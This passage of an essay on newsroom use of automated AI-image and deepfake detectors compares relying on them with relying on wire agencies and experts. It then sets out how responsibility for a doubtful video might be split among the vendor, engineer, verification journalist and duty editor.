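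There is no comparable evidence that journalists lose skill. The closest result is the month-long experiment in which members of the public became worse at judging headlines without a chatbot. Spotting a polyp is also more like spotting a distorted hand in an AI picture than finding a witness. If journalists keep phoning people and tracing footage, they will probably keep those abilities even if they get worse at recognising AI pictures by eye. Beginners may be at greater risk, because software could take over the routine checks they would have learned from. A newsroom could test for this by occasionally giving staff old clips to verify without the detector.

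### The comparison with wire services and experts

A sceptic could reply that editors have always relied on other people's judgement. A regional newspaper prints reports from agencies such as Reuters about countries where it has no staff, and the New York Times relied on Jeffrey Lewis to identify a missile fragment. That doesn't make Reuters or Lewis the editor of those newspapers, because the editor still chose whom to trust, decided how much weight to give the information and could have left it out.

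Relying on others doesn't in itself remove editorial judgement. It would be unreasonable to expect every editor to understand how a neural network works, just as few could identify an Iranian missile themselves. An editor can use a detector responsibly without that knowledge if they know how often it is wrong on similar material.

But an editor can question an expert, for example by asking Lewis which feature identified the missile and what would change his mind, while many detectors return only a number. Agencies also have reputations at stake and tell clients about their mistakes, as ANP did when it warned RTL about the pictures from Iran. If a detector misses a fake, the newsroom gets no correction unless it or the vendor has arranged to look for errors.

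Courts in several American states have protected newspapers that reprinted a reputable news agency's story without reason to doubt it, and German law gives publishers similar protection. No equally settled rule covers a newspaper that relied on an automated detector. Courts could develop one, but they would probably want evidence of the tool's reliability first.

The Iranian pictures also weaken the reply, because they show that Deutsche Welle and Der Spiegel had in effect let agencies decide which pictures were genuine. This usually worked well. An editor who relies on a detector in the same way is following an old practice, but a detector comes with weaker guarantees than an agency and is harder to question.

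### Responsibility for one doubtful video

The clip of the collapsing bridge, which a detector scored at 0.62, shows how responsibility might be divided. If the vendor hid a known weakness, the duty editor shouldn't take all the blame within the newsroom. If the vendor disclosed the weakness and the newsroom's engineer never passed the warning on, the engineer should answer for that. The publisher remains legally responsible to the public in both cases. The table shows one reasonable division of responsibility, although a vendor's contract may exclude much of what the first row assigns to the vendor.

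| Person or company | Controls | Should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | The training data, the model, its updates and usually the default threshold | Honest error rates, known weaknesses and advance notice of changes |
| Newsroom engineer | Which clips the software scans, any adjustable threshold, who sees the 0.62 and what the system records | Testing the detector on the newsroom's own material and telling staff about its limits |
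| Verification journalist | The search for earlier copies, the request for the original file, the comparison with street-level pictures and the call to the local authority | The quality of those checks and a clear account of what remains uncertain |
| Duty editor | Whether to run the clip, add a caveat, wait or drop it | The decision, the reason for following or overriding the flag, and a prompt correction if it was wrong |
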